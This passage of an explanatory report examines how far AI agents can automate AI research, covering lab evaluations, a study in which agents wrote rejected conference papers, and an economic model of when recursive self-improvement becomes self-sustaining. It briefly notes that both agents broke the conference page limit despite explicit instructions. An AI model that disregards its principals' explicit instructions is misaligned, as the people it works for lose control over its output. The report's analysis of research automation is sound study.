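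The agents designed all their own experiments, which is more than optimising a given piece of code. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated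 better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

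Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike any it has processed before.

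Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for experiments and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

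The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors', but dropped them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer raised many of the objections the human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

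When Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, they saw most of the same failures. This agent did use up its budget, but it did so in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea.

Two questions are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest models. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias can't explain all the faults, since both papers broke the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions.

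A developer could improve such agents by using a good AI reviewer's assessments as the reward in reinforcement learning. The experiment does not show that its AI reviewer was good enough for this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues also point out that AI progress may not depend on open-ended research of this kind. If most improvements come from optimising what a program can measure, agents with poor judgement could still speed up progress considerably.

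### The threshold for self-sustaining improvement

Speeding up progress is not the same as making it sustain itself. Suppose a new model is one point better on some measure of capability, and its help with research makes the next model half a point better than it would otherwise have been. That half point brings another quarter of a point, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Suppose each gain in AI capability helps produce another gain r times as large. If r is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and the process dies out unless people add something new. The total is then 1/(1 − r) times the original gain, so an r of 0.5 eventually doubles it and an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and growth accelerates until something lowers r.

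Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster even if the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the automated researchers improve.

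In their model, better AI increases research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The product of the three corresponds to r in the series above.

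Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the factors from existing data:

- For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
- For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Because they define capability as the exponential of the index score, the elasticity is 6.5.

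The condition then depends on how much each ECI point adds to research productivity. It must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

There is almost no direct evidence on that number, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the company's poll, each of the 16 points added about 9%. Then r is 6.5 × ln 4 / 16, or 0.56, and one point of progress eventually becomes about 2.3. By this estimate, the feedback is strong but not self-sustaining.

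The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold rise in productivity very likely an overestimate. The same calculation with other inputs gives these values of r:

| Rise in productivity over 16 ECI points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
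|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest estimates crosses the threshold. It also assumes that research effort still triples each year, but effort may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster for the same progress, the return to research would be lower, and so would r.

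But r is probably rising over time, which an average over 16 points would hide. Suppose staff became only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points, then reached four times their original productivity over the next eight. Each of the later points would then have added about 15%, roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

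### Compounding without general capability

A feedback loop in AI research requires only the skills that improve that research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A laboratory could train models on one optimisation benchmark after another and enter an accelerating loop while its models improved much more slowly at legal work or visual design. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration confined to easily checked work more likely in the near term than a broad one.

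Narrow progress could lead to broad gains. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with every kind of task.

A narrow loop could also stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. The total can't fall below 50 however efficient that process becomes, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

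A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect. Some better algorithms are useful only in very large training runs. In an extreme version of this idea, capability depends on algorithms (A) and training compute (T) as follows:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvement in A adds no capability until the company gets more computing power. Revenue from better models can help pay for that power, but Cunningham and colleagues leave this slower feedback out of their main estimate.

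### What the companies and their critics expect

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Researchers usually make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models can already do much of this work. Even if Claude never learns to judge which problems matter, each researcher who can will be able to direct far more work than before. Favaro and Clark also think models may eventually acquire this judgement, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

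Their argument supports a large rise in productivity better than it supports compounding. A laboratory that becomes ten times as productive makes faster progress, but its pace will keep rising only if the next model again raises productivity by enough. If human judgement becomes the main bottleneck, each new model may add less than the last.

Clark has estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Company leaders can see results that outsiders can't, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth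 in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave a median of 8%.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Naam, in a September 2026 post, interpreted OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. METR's November estimate suggests a larger effect than Todd thought likely, at least at one company. It does not show whether the effect will keep growing, because we would expect a single rise to a faster pace whether r is 0.5 or slightly above 1.

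More benchmark scores would not settle whether gains compound. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that even an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking other quantities, such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

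Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running models for research. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could assign some of its researchers to the newest model and the rest to one that scores a point lower on the ECI. If the other estimates are right, the group with the better model would have to do about 15% more research for progress to sustain itself.
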